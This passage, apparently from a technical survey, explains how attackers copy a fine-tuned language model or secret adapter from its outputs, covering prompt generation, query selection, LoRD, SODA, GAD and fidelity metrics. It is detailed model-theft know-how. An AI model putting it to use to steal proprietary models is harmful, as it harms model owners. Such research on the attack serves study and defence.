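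Generating the prompts from one seed instead of 35 still gave a score of 48.03%. These differences are small partly because all versions shared 40 starter examples, and training on those alone brought the model to 47.27%. The tests also measure medical knowledge, and a copy can improve on them without becoming more like GPT-4.1.

If the attacker has no seed questions, a model can write prompts from the product's public description. StolenLoRA generated its pictures from such prompts, using a language model to fill in a template (subject, background, angle, lighting, style) from the class names. With the same base and no selection of queries, the copy reached 82.38% on rooms. This fell to 80.94% without the template and 74.70% without the language model.

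This approach works unusually well for classifiers because the list of classes describes everything a classifier can output. A language model's product page never lists everything the model does, so prompts written from the page will cover the advertised functions and miss the rest.

Prompts can also come from a model that was trained on them. A chat model receives every conversation in a fixed template, with one marker that opens the user's turn and another that opens the model's. Xu and colleagues gave two Llama-3 chat models only the marker for the user's turn. Because a language model continues the text it receives, these models wrote a plausible user request. The researchers collected 4 million requests this way and had the same models answer them. More than half of the requests from the larger model were for information, but a system prompt naming a field such as math could steer requests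 toward that field. The Llama-3 base model trained on this data did about as well as Meta's own chat version on some tasks.

Xu and colleagues suspected that the models were drawing on some memory of their training prompts. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, tested this on OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They generated a million samples and searched for each one's closest match in meaning among 939,000 fine-tuning examples. Many samples were near-copies with small changes, such as different numbers in a multiple-choice question. Comparing the texts character by character would have missed at least nine in ten of them. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning on math problems, reproduced some of its training questions word for word.

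The model reproduced some examples much more readily than others, especially those with similar text in its earlier training data. Barbero and colleagues then trained an OLMo 2 base on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with one trained on the original data. The model trained on extracted examples came close to the other or beat it on most of eight benchmarks, but scored 50.3% against 66.2% on following instructions. The researchers suspect that too few of the extracted examples involved following instructions. If so, the copy was weaker in this area because the prompts didn't cover it well enough.

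This method requires control over the template, which users have with open models but normally not with a closed service. An attacker could instead run it on a public chat model with the same base as the target, but the requests would reflect that model's training, which did not include the owner's private prompts.

### An example: insurance-claim letters

Suppose a company fine-tunes a public base model to write letters about insurance claims. An adjuster pastes in notes from the claim file, and the model writes a letter to the policyholder. The company has trained it to cite the relevant policy clause, explain deductions for wear, apply each state's deadlines and avoid admitting liability while a claim is in dispute. Most letters approve a claim, deny it or ask for documents. A few concern suspected fraud or a death.

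An attacker might try any of these pools:

| Prompt pool | What it would draw out | What it would leave unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Public questions and complaints about insurance | Policy vocabulary, common disputes, tone toward policyholders | Letters based on an adjuster's notes, with their abbreviations and missing facts |
| Prompts a model writes from the product page | Ordinary approvals, denials and requests for documents | Rules the page doesn't mention, contradictory notes, fraud and death claims |
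| Prompts grown from ten water-damage claims | Exclusions and deductions for water damage, in detail | Car and injury claims, and state deadlines if no prompt names a state |

The product-page pool would probably produce the most convincing copy, since it matches the everyday work. The copy's failures would occur on unusual files. Given a disputed claim, it might write a polite, well-organized letter that admits liability, because nothing in its training showed that the target avoids this. Combining the pools would help, but the attacker would still learn that the rule exists only if a prompt happened to involve a disputed claim.

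Even a sample of the company's real traffic would cover rare cases poorly. If one claim in 500 involves suspected fraud, a random sample of 1,000 requests contains two such claims on average. The chance that it contains none is (1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%.

### Asking only where the copy is unsure

Queries cost money, so an attacker may prefer not to spend them on prompts that the copy already answers as the target would. Choosing training examples by how informative they are likely to be is known as active learning, and *LLM on a Budget* (2025) describes its common rules. Uncertainty sampling picks the inputs on which the current model is least sure of the label. Query-by-committee trains several models and picks the inputs on which they disagree most. For a classifier, uncertainty can be as simple as

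1 − max p(c | x)

where the maximum is over the classes c. A copy that gives its favorite class 99% has an uncertainty of 0.01, and one that gives it 40% has an uncertainty of 0.60.

The fuller version of StolenLoRA uses both the copy's uncertainty and a guessed label, the class name used to generate each picture. If the copy predicts that label with at least 95% confidence, the attacker trains on it without querying the fine-tuned model. Of the remaining pictures, the attacker queries the ones the copy is least confident about.

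With a base different from the target's, selecting which pictures to send beat sending them without selection on all five tasks, by 1.4 to 13.3 points. With the target's own base, selection gained at most 1.7 points on three tasks and lost 2.1 on birds and 6.3 on flowers. The fuller version also corrects doubtful labels during training, which makes selection look more effective than it is. Without that correction, selection did worse than no selection on both tasks that Wang and colleagues checked with the target's own base, but still did better with the different base.

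ActiveThief, another attack in the same tests, applies active learning to the photograph collection that KnockoffNets uses. When both attacks used the same base, ActiveThief's results ranged from 2.2 points worse than KnockoffNets to 1.4 points better. Selecting queries carefully therefore seems to help little, even on classifiers, for someone who already has the right base.

### Why open-ended text is harder

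With a class label, a single query settles the copy's doubt. A claim letter has many acceptable versions, and the usual measure of uncertainty for text can't tell a choice of words from a gap in knowledge. This measure is the copy's average loss on its own answer,

−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer. If the copy is torn between opening with "We regret" and "Unfortunately", the loss goes up, although either would do. If the copy has never come across the rule about disputed claims, it may admit liability with complete confidence, and the loss stays low.

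An attacker copying a classifier can guess the target's answer from a class name without sending a query. There is no good equivalent for a model that writes text, because the attacker has to query the target to find out how it would word a letter.

Research on text generation has repeatedly found that rules for selecting training examples can fail to beat random choice. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Multiple Correct Outputs* (2019) reported that existing uncertainty rules were no better than random choice when several answers are correct, and proposed one that did better for answering questions about images. *DUAL* (2025) notes that random choice often wins on generation tasks other than translation, partly because they lack a clearly defined right answer. *ATGen* (2025) warns that rules with a clear advantage in text classification need careful testing before being used for generation.

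The best results for adaptive selection come from problems with a definite answer. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) had a small model answer math and logic questions, then selected the 1,000 questions where its loss on its own answers was highest. A stronger model wrote and solved a new question based on each one. The researchers then retrained the small model from its starting point on all the data collected so far, and repeated the cycle.

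For the same number of examples, this worked better than generating them all in advance. The simple loss also did at least as well as using a large model to grade the answers, and often better. Part of the reason is that the stronger model wrote hard new questions when given hard ones, so the selection steered what it wrote. Uncertainty is also more likely to mean that the model can't do the task when it is solving an arithmetic problem than when it is writing the opening of a letter.

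Outright mistakes do not always show what the copy still has to learn. Li, Zhang and Dong reworded 179 medical questions that a model had answered wrongly, and it then answered 129 correctly. Most of these errors therefore depended on the wording, and an attacker who treated them as gaps in medical knowledge would have used queries on material the copy had already learned.

This is why MapSteal, the method in *Let Them Steal* (2026), chooses questions without consulting the copy. The paper compares it with EvoKD, which writes new examples in response to the copy's predictions, on 18 combinations of model size and test. EvoKD left the copy worse than before training in 10 of them, with large differences between runs, while MapSteal improved it in all 18. MapSteal scored best in 12, and the other 6 went to QEDKS, which selects queries by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to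 a model.

Even knowing exactly where the copy and the target differ may not help. *Streaming On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested this with tokens rather than prompts, training a student only at selected tokens of its solutions to school math problems. Choosing the tokens where the student's probabilities differed most from the teacher's gave an average accuracy of 66.74%, against 71.55% for tokens chosen at random. A large difference can mean that the student isn't ready to learn what the teacher would do there. An attacker who sees only text couldn't use this selection rule, because it requires the target's probabilities.

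All these rules also rank prompts the attacker already has or can generate. If none of the candidates describes a disputed claim, no measure of uncertainty will select a prompt that does.

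## Turning sampled outputs into a trained copy

The simplest method is ordinary fine-tuning on the collected prompts and answers. More elaborate methods also sample answers from the copy and compare them with the target's.

### One training example

Suppose the insurance model reads an adjuster's notes on a burst pipe and answers "Claim denied". Treat this as three tokens: "Claim", "denied" and a marker that ends the answer. The training program joins the prompt and the answer and runs the copy over the whole sequence. At each position the copy gives a probability to every token that might come next, based on the real text before it. The cross-entropy loss is

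L = −Σ log p_copy(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and yₜ is the answer's token at position t. The sum covers only the answer. The copy still reads the prompt, but the program masks the prompt's tokens, meaning that it leaves them out of the loss, because the attacker wants a model that answers adjusters' notes and not one that writes them.

| Target's token | Copy's probability | Loss |
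|---|---|---|
| Claim | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| denied | 0.2 | 1.609 |
| End marker | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| Whole answer | 0.09 | 2.408 |

Two thirds of the loss comes from "denied", because the copy gave it a probability of only 0.2. Suppose it gave "approved" a probability of 0.7. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the copy's probability for that token, minus 1 if the token is the one in the target's output. One training step therefore raises the logit of "denied" in proportion to 0.8 and lowers that of "approved" in proportion to 0.7. The copy already gave the end marker a probability of 0.9, so the end marker's logit rises in proportion to only 0.1.

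The program then works backward through the network to find which weights would produce these changes. It adjusts all the weights in full fine-tuning, but only the matrices A and B when using an adapter.

In their benchmark of extraction attacks, Liu and colleagues trained a rank-16 adapter this way, using each of the target's answers once. They averaged over 32 examples before each update, so 1,000 answers gave only about 31 updates.

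### What a sampled answer leaves out

At each position, the target computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (50,304 for the small Pythia models), but the loss uses only the token that was sampled. If the target gave "denied" 60%, "approved" 30% and "pending" 10%, an attacker who sees only "denied" can't tell this from a target that gave "denied" 100%.

*On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, points out that with enough randomly sampled answers, the average training signal is the same as the probabilities would give. Training on text therefore doesn't bias the attacker's copy, but the signal can be much less precise. Estimating the 30% to within about 5 percentage points takes roughly 100 samples of the same prompt, and this measures only one position, since answers that begin differently soon have nothing in common. Fine-tuning needs only one answer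 per prompt because it combines what it learns from similar prompts.

How much the probabilities would help depends on the task. Tang and colleagues found that a student picked up its teacher's animal preferences in fewer steps when trained on the teacher's probabilities than when trained on its text. A few hundred different texts, each used several times, gave about 90% of the effect of 20,000. In *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to 64 questions about everyday physical tasks. Its accuracy was 75.9% with probabilities and 76.0% without. Each question had two possible answers, so the probabilities could add little.

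### Forward and reverse divergence

When the attacker can see probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence can compare the two models at each position, and it has two versions. Write p(v) for the target's probability of token v and q(v) for the copy's. The forward version, the one behind ordinary fine-tuning, is

Σ p(v) log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

and the reverse version is

Σ q(v) log [ q(v) / p(v) ]

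Forward and reverse KL divergence are both zero when the copy matches the target exactly. Forward KL weights each token by the target's probability of writing it, so it penalizes the copy for giving low probability to tokens the target might write. Reverse KL weights each token by the copy's probability instead, so it penalizes the copy for favoring tokens the target is unlikely to write.

Suppose the target would write "denied" or "declined" equally often, and "approved" very rarely. Compare two imperfect copies:

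| | Target | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| denied | 0.49 | 0.333 | 0.96 |
| declined | 0.49 | 0.333 | 0.02 |
| approved | 0.02 | 0.333 | 0.02 |
| Forward KL | | 0.32 | 1.24 |
| Reverse KL | | 0.68 | 0.58 |

The forward divergence is lower for copy A, which produces both wordings but approves a third of the claims, while the reverse divergence is lower for copy B, which produces only one of the wordings but makes the right decision.

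*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that the two lead to different compromises when the student can't reproduce the teacher exactly. A copy trained from the target's own base with a large enough adapter can in principle reproduce the target, so the choice between the two should matter less there than when a small model imitates a large one.

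The reverse divergence needs the target's probability for words that the copy chose, and text sampled from the target doesn't provide it.

### Training on one text and writing another

During fine-tuning, the copy continues text that the target wrote, but in use it continues its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If the copy opens a letter on a disputed claim with an apology that the target would never make, it has to continue from that apology without any training example of how to do so.

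Small error rates add up over a long answer. If a copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each token of writing something the target never would, it has a 39% chance of doing so at least once in 500 tokens (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). The effect on the rest of the answer depends on whether the copy can recover. Song and Zheng cite a result by Ross and colleagues (2011), from research on imitating experts, that in the worst case the imitator's total error grows with the square of the length, so doubling the length can quadruple it. The error grows more slowly if the expert also advises on the situations the imitator reaches, provided the expert knows how to recover from them.

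On-policy distillation applies this idea to language models. The copy writes an answer, and the target, without writing anything itself, computes how likely it would have been to choose each token. In Thinking Machines Lab's version, each token gets the reward

rₜ = log p_target(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p_copy(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the copy assigns "approved" a probability of 0.7 where the target would assign it 0.02, the reward is log(0.02/0.7), or about −3.6, and training makes the word less likely. The average reward over the copy's own answers is the negative of the reverse divergence.

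In one of the lab's examples, a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the student did the arithmetic without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher most heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It didn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text.

The lab first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 400,000 worked solutions, after which it scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems. On-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts then raised the score to 70%. The lab estimated that fine-tuning alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, but it extrapolated that figure from a trend line and did not run the training. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have reported using on-policy distillation or a similar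 method.

However, a negative reward makes the copy less likely to write a token without indicating what it should write instead. Song and Zheng explain that the other tokens gain probability in proportion to what the copy already gives them, so a token with almost no probability gains almost none. This is one reason to begin with ordinary fine-tuning, which raises the probability of such tokens directly. The target's feedback may also be poor after the copy makes a mistake that the target would never have made.

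*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives two conditions for success: the teacher and student must have compatible ways of thinking, and the teacher must be able to do something the student hasn't learned. A target and copy with the same base should easily meet the first condition. Whether they meet the second depends on how much the owner's fine-tuning added to the base.

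An attacker who can read only text can't compute this reward. According to *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the attacker has to use the target's text to derive feedback on whatever the copy is currently writing. LoRD, SODA and GAD are all attempts at some version of this.

### LoRD: comparing the copy's own answers

LoRD, the method of Liang and colleagues, has the copy write two answers to each prompt. After further training, it checks how much more or less likely each answer has become. The answer that gained more becomes the positive example, y⁺, on the theory that training is moving the copy toward the target and this answer lies in the same direction. The other becomes the negative example, y⁻. Leaving out a final rescaling, the loss for one prompt is

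log [ p(y⁻) / p(y⁺) ] + clip( log [ p(y⁻) / p(y*) ] )

where p is the copy's probability and y* is the target's answer. The first term makes the better of the copy's two answers more likely than the worse one. The second does the same for the target's answer, with a limit (the clip) on how strongly it can pull. If neither of the copy's answers looks promising, as often happens early on, the target's answer takes the place of y⁺.

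Liang and colleagues note that without the second term, nothing from the target would affect the choice of y⁺ after the early phase, so the copy would soon reward its own outputs. The comparison is also limited by the quality of the copy's answers. If both of its letters admit liability, ranking them can't teach it to avoid doing so, and it has to learn that from the target's letter.

In the paper, LoRD improved on plain fine-tuning, but mostly by small margins. With 64 queries, it scored 78.5% on the physical-tasks questions, compared with 76.0% for plain fine-tuning and 82.8% for the target. With 16 queries, it improved Finnish-to-English translation from 17.3 to 19.6 BLEU and German-to-English from 30.2 to 30.8, though the German gain was smaller than the variation between runs. It made no clear difference on summarization, which plain fine-tuning already copied well.

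### SODA: the target's answer against the base's

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, have the untrained base answer every prompt once, before any training. Each prompt then has a preferred answer, y⁺, from the target and a rejected one, y⁻, from the base. After a short round of plain fine-tuning, which produces a reference model with probabilities p_ref, they train the copy with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method developed for learning from human preferences. Its loss for one pair is

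−log σ( β log [ p(y⁺) / p_ref(y⁺) ] − β log [ p(y⁻) / p_ref(y⁻) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the copy may move from the reference model. The loss falls when the target's answer becomes more likely, relative to the reference, and the base's answer becomes less so. Plain fine-tuning does only the first of these.

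SODA works better when the rejected answers are the copy's own. Chen and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-Chat as the target. GPT-4o graded each answer against one it had written itself, with a score of 50 meaning equally good. On logged chat prompts, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.5 after plain fine-tuning and 49.2 with SODA, but only 48.0 when the rejected answers came from another model. Replacing the rejected answers with fresh ones partway through training also hurt. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the partly trained copy no longer being reliably worse than the target.

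For the same reason, Chen and colleagues expect SODA to work less well when the student starts out nearly as good as the teacher. This is a concern for anyone copying a fine-tuned model from its own base. On a request that the owner's training barely affected, the base and the target write the same kind of letter, differing only by chance. Over many such pairs, their effects on the student should roughly cancel, but they add noise. On a disputed claim, the two letters would differ in the way the owner intended, and the pair would isolate that difference better than the target's letter alone. It might therefore help to select prompts on which the two models clearly disagree, though they used their pairs unfiltered.

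### GAD: a discriminator as the judge

Generative adversarial distillation, or GAD, trains a second model to tell the copy's answers from the target's. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, build this discriminator from the copy's own weights and have it give each answer y a score D(y). It learns by reducing

−log σ( D(y*) − D(y) )

where y* is the target's answer and y is the copy's, so it learns to score the target higher. The copy, meanwhile, writes eight answers to each prompt. A reinforcement learning method called GRPO makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Both models keep training, so the discriminator has to find new differences as the copy removes the old ones.

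Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, work out what an ideal discriminator would learn. For a given prompt, its score would be

log p_target(y | x) − log p_copy(y | x) + a constant

Apart from the constant, this is the sum of the per-token rewards in on-policy distillation. GAD thus estimates from text alone what could be computed directly from the target's probabilities if they were available. But it produces one number for the whole answer rather than one per token, and that number is only as accurate as the discriminator.

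That accuracy depends on keeping the copy and the discriminator in balance. When Chi and colleagues froze the discriminator, the copy learned to exploit its weaknesses after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When they skipped the discriminator's preliminary training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen copy scored 49.0 on chat prompts, compared with 49.2 for plain fine-tuning and 50.8 for the full method.

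If the discriminator is retrained only on the copy's latest answers, its ideal scores change whenever the copy's mix of answers shifts, and it stops training on any kind of mistake missing from those answers. Ma and colleagues therefore drew half of the copy's answers used in this training from a pool of recent ones. They give an example with two kinds of answer, A and B. If the target writes A 80% of the time and the copy 20%, the ideal scores for A and B differ by log 16, or 2.77. If half of the pooled answers are A, including them shrinks the gap to 2.01, and the reward reacts less to any single update. Training with the pool raised the copy's average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over standard GAD.

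Their results also make GAD's advantage look less certain. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen copy, standard GAD beat plain fine-tuning by 1.9, 0.5 or 0.1 points, depending on the judge model. In one training run, the discriminator still distinguished the copy from the target in 89% of pairs on average, even though judges rated the copy close to its reference answers.

Chi and colleagues also found that plain fine-tuning produced answers more like the target's than GAD did. On logged chat prompts, the target's answers averaged 329 tokens, while those of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen copy averaged 319 after plain fine-tuning and 439 after GAD. The plainly fine-tuned copy also shared more short phrases with the target. The GAD copy got higher grades and may be the better assistant, but some of its advantage could simply reflect its longer answers, since the judge was told to consider the level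 of detail.

GAD also takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues put its training time for a 7-billion-parameter model at about 40 hours on eight H100 processors, compared with 4 hours for SODA. In the matched comparison by Liu and colleagues, neither LoRD nor GAD consistently beat plain fine-tuning. The main tests in the original papers used GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-5-Chat as the target, so they don't show how much the methods help when the copy and the target have the same base.

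### Choices when the base is shared

Someone copying a small adapter can usually train a small adapter too. The main weakness of small adapters appears with large amounts of data. Thinking Machines Lab found that a rank-32 adapter fine-tuned on 400,000 prompts trailed full fine-tuning by 13% on the competition math problems, and by 6% after on-policy distillation. An attacker with a few thousand answers has far less data, so the number of answers is more likely to be the limit than the adapter's size. But if the owner changed all the weights in a long training run, a small adapter may not represent the result.

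The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may matter as much as the rank. Liu and colleagues gave all six attacks the same rank-16 adapter, but they trained two of them, QEDKS and Model Leeching, at ten times the learning rate they used for plain fine-tuning, and for two passes through the data instead of one. These settings may explain some of the differences between attacks in their benchmark.

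Many public models come in a raw version, which only continues text, and a chat version, which the developer has trained further to follow instructions. The best starting point for a copy is the version the target's owner used. If the owner used the raw version, a copyist who starts from the chat version also has to undo the developer's chat training. If the owner used the chat version, a copyist who starts from the raw one has to rely on the target's answers alone to teach the copy to hold a conversation.

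Training can also make a chat model worse at following instructions. Thinking Machines Lab found this when it trained Qwen3-8B on the contents of company documents. Mixing in ordinary chat answers helped prevent the decline, and answers written by Qwen3-8B itself worked better than those of the larger Qwen3-32B. Whether to prevent the decline when copying a model depends on the goal. If the owner's training caused it in the target, an exact copy would have it too, but a competitor would prefer a model without it.

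Sampling temperature controls how random the target's answers are. The target divides its logits by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature favors the most likely tokens. In the earlier example, the target assigned "denied", "approved" and "pending" probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.8, these become about 65%, 28% and 7%. At 0, the target outputs "denied" every time.

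Liu and colleagues collected the target's answers at temperature 0, which makes an experiment repeatable and gives the copy the target's most likely wording. However, repeated sampling at this setting won't reveal the alternatives, and a copy trained long enough on such answers would assign them a higher probability than the target does. At temperature 1, the samples follow the target's real probabilities but include its occasional odd choices. A service may not let users set the temperature.

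With a budget of 1,000 queries, asking the target for four answers per prompt leaves room for only 250 prompts. The extra answers show which parts of a letter the target varies and which it keeps fixed, but they show nothing about kinds of claim the attacker never asked about, so new prompts are probably a better use of the budget in most cases. Extra answers from the copy don't add to the text queries the target's owner sees, because the attacker runs the copy and pays only for computing. LoRD uses two of these answers per prompt, Thinking Machines Lab used four, and GAD uses eight.

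## Measuring how close the copy is

A copy's capability is how well its outputs match the correct answers on a task, and its fidelity is how closely they match the target's outputs, right or wrong. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that the two goals conflict whenever the target is imperfect. Suppose the insurance model wrongly denies claims for mold after a burst pipe. A copy that pays those claims is more capable but less faithful than one that denies them.

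Someone who wants to use the copy as a stand-in for the target needs fidelity, though a competitor can do without it. An attacker might search the copy for inputs that fool it and then try them on the target, which works better if the two models make the same mistakes. An outside researcher using the copy to study a model with secret weights would need fidelity for the same reason.

Fidelity can rise while capability falls. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, trained a student image classifier to imitate a teacher of identical design. With little training data, the student was more accurate than its teacher. With more data, it agreed with the teacher more often but became less accurate. When the teacher was a group of three networks, which was much better than any one network trained alone, agreement and accuracy rose together. Copying a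 secret adapter is probably closer to the case with the three-network teacher, at least early in training, because the target is much better than the base at whatever the owner taught it.

### The usual measures

Write A for a model's accuracy on a set of test questions, p for the target's probabilities and q for the copy's.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy ratio | A_copy / A_target | Capability |
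| Share of the gap closed | (A_copy − A_base) / (A_target − A_base) | Capability gained from copying |
| Answer agreement | Share of questions on which copy and target give the same answer | Fidelity |
| Text overlap | Shared phrases (BLEU) or similarity of meaning (BERTScore) between the two models' answers | Fidelity |
| Preference win rate | (wins + half of ties) / comparisons | Quality as a judge sees it |
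| Divergence | Average of Σ p log(p/q) over prompts and positions | Fidelity |

Suppose the base answers 40% of the test questions correctly, the target 70% and the copy 61%. The copy's accuracy ratio is 61/70, or 87%, but the share of the gap closed is (61 − 40)/(70 − 40) = 21/30, or 70%. The accuracy ratio is higher because it includes accuracy the base already had, and the untuned base alone has a ratio of 40/70, or 57%. StolenLoRA's success rate is an accuracy ratio, so it also includes the base's existing accuracy.

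Neither figure shows whether the copy and the target get the same questions right. Out of 100 questions, the possibilities are:

| | Both right | Only target right | Only copy right | Both wrong | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most overlap | 61 | 9 | 0 | 30 | 91 |
| No relation | 42.7 | 27.3 | 18.3 | 11.7 | 54.4 |
| Least overlap | 31 | 39 | 30 | 0 | 31 |

In the top row, the target also gets right all 61 questions the copy gets right, and both miss the 30 the target gets wrong, so they match on 61 + 30 = 91 questions. In the bottom row, the copy gets all 30 of the target's failures right, so the models match only on the copy's other 31 correct answers. The middle row assumes the two models' results are independent, so both are right with probability 0.61 × 0.70 = 0.427, and they still match more than half the time.

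High agreement is therefore weak evidence of copying when both models are good. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of questions, and the 75% model must agree with it on at least 70%, though neither is a copy.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because two models can both be right without either having learned from the other. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compared particle physics classifiers trained with and without a teacher. In all 30 teacher–student pairs, the student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained alone. The equivalent test for a language model is to count how often the copy gives the same wrong answer on questions the target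 got wrong, since two models can be wrong in different ways.

The share of the gap closed can mislead when the gap is small. In one test by Mansurov and colleagues, the fine-tuned teacher scored 88.57% on a set of science questions, slightly below its own base at 89.42%. A student trained on the teacher's text scored 90.19%. The formula gives 0.77 divided by −0.85, or −91%, even though the student beat both models. When the gap is positive, the test still needs enough questions to measure the share reliably. With 200 questions, a score of 61% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, which is 11% of a 30-point gap but 69% of a 5-point gap.

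### Comparing free text and probabilities

A claim letter has no single answer to check, so researchers measure how similar two letters are. BLEU counts the short word sequences they share and penalizes a text that is too short. BERTScore uses a language model to represent each token in context, matches each token to the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. It can score "declined" as close to "denied", but it may also give a high score to two letters that are identical except that one denies the claim and the other approves it.

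Liu and colleagues benchmarked six attacks and measured fidelity with BERTScore, rescaled so that low scores can be negative. Copies made by Model Leeching averaged 61.05% on six capability tests, close to the best result of 61.12%, but had the lowest fidelity, at 0.073. QEDKS had the highest fidelity, at 0.349, and averaged 59.10% on the tests. Model Leeching trains only on the answer extracted from each response, so its copies learn to solve tasks but not to write like the target.

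Closeness to a teacher also predicts accuracy poorly across models. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, trained Qwen and Llama students of several sizes on larger models' outputs. On six math tests, they found no significant correlation between a student's performance and how much its reasoning overlapped with the teacher's, measured by BLEU. On one of the tests, students that agreed more with their teachers' answers tended to do worse (rank correlation −0.63). These comparisons mix students of different sizes, and agreement fell as the students got larger, so they don't show that making a particular student more faithful would hurt it. By contrast, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that gains in agreement and gains from distillation rose together on small datasets.

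Divergence is more sensitive than either text or answers because it registers the words a model nearly chose. Only the target's owner, or a researcher using an open model as the target, can usually calculate it. A related measure, which *ResOPD* (2026) uses, is how surprising the target finds the copy's writing:

average of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

over tokens y that the copy wrote. In that paper's math experiment, this fell from about 0.46 to 0.36 per token during training. But the measure equals the reverse divergence plus the randomness (entropy) of the copy's own output, and a copy can lower it just by becoming more predictable. A copy that repeats itself may score well because repeated phrases are easy to predict.

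Liu and colleagues therefore also measured repetition, the share of four-token sequences in an answer that had appeared earlier in the same answer. Repetition was 12% for plain fine-tuning and 56% for GAD.

Next-token agreement also overstates how close the copy is, because much of any text is easy to predict. In one experiment in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), models already agreed with their teacher on 76 to 81% of tokens before they were trained to match it. In another, Pythia models reached 92 to 96% agreement with a teacher that generalized better, but their accuracy on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data stayed close to that of models trained without a teacher.

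### Controls

Any test used on the copy should also be run on the untuned base. Liu and colleagues asked several models 508 multiple-choice questions and counted how often each gave the same answer as the target, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Three copies built on the untuned Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the target on 25.2%, 25.4% and 46.7% of questions. The untuned model agreed on 27.8%, so two of the copies were no closer to the target than the base they were built on. The ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, which was not a copy in this experiment, agreed on 70.5%.

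A copy may also improve for reasons unrelated to the target's secret training. Fine-tuning on any tidy set of answers can teach a base model to stop on time or put its answer where the grader checks. A study can control for this by training a second copy the same way on the same prompts, but with answers from the untuned base or an unrelated model. Stanton and colleagues recommend this control for fidelity. If both copies agree with the target equally often, the agreement comes from general ability rather than from learning the target's behavior.

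Mansurov and colleagues ran such a control on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. A small Qwen model improved from 26.26% to 29.80% after training on number lists generated by a teacher that had trained on GPQA. It reached 28.28% when the lists came from a teacher that had not. Over half of the 3.54-point gain therefore had nothing to do with the teacher's training on GPQA, and the remaining 1.52 points amount to three of the 198 questions in this version of the test. The result was clearer when the student trained on the teachers' answers to ordinary instructions. It scored 31.31% with the GPQA-trained teacher and stayed at 26.26% with the other.

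Some similarity measures can hide the difference between a model's teacher and an unrelated model. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 handling customer-service tasks with software tools. Before and after training, they compared the order of its tool calls with Claude's and, as a control, with DeepSeek R1's. On a standard measure, similarity to Claude rose by 0.23, but similarity to R1 also rose by 0.20, even though R1 was not used as a teacher. Any competent agent has to call the cancellation tool to cancel a flight, so learning the task makes a model more similar to every other model that can do it. On the researchers' own measure, which is based on habits such as optional tool calls and double-checking, similarity to Claude rose by 0.13 and similarity to R1 fell by 0.05.

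Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained the same students on answers from three versions of one teacher. One version was the plain model, one had been trained to accept risks of harm to people when avoiding them conflicted with a business goal, and one had been trained to avoid those risks. All three answered the same science and math questions, and only correct answers were used for training. A Qwen student of the harm-avoiding version later avoided harm in 58.7% of test scenarios, compared with 31.0% for the student of the harm-accepting version. Their accuracies on held-out science questions were 56.0% and 57.9%, so a capability test alone would have shown little difference between them. Because the questions and training were the same, the difference in behavior must come from the teacher.

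The test prompts must also be new to the copy, or a high score may only show that it memorized answers. How new they should be depends on the claim. Tang and Yen used 1,131 unseen questions from the subjects in the training data and 5,753 from other subjects, which separates learning the subjects from improving more generally. Liu and colleagues removed training prompts that matched a test question, ignoring capitals and spacing, but this leaves reworded versions in place.

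Fidelity on one kind of prompt is a poor predictor of fidelity on another. Jagielski and colleagues found that models trained to match a clothing classifier agreed with it on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures, 67.1% of pictures altered to cause mistakes, and 60.2% of pictures made of random noise.

### The target's own variation

A language model usually draws its words at random, so it doesn't always agree with itself. If it gives its possible answers probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, two samples for the same prompt agree with probability

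p₁² + p₂² + …

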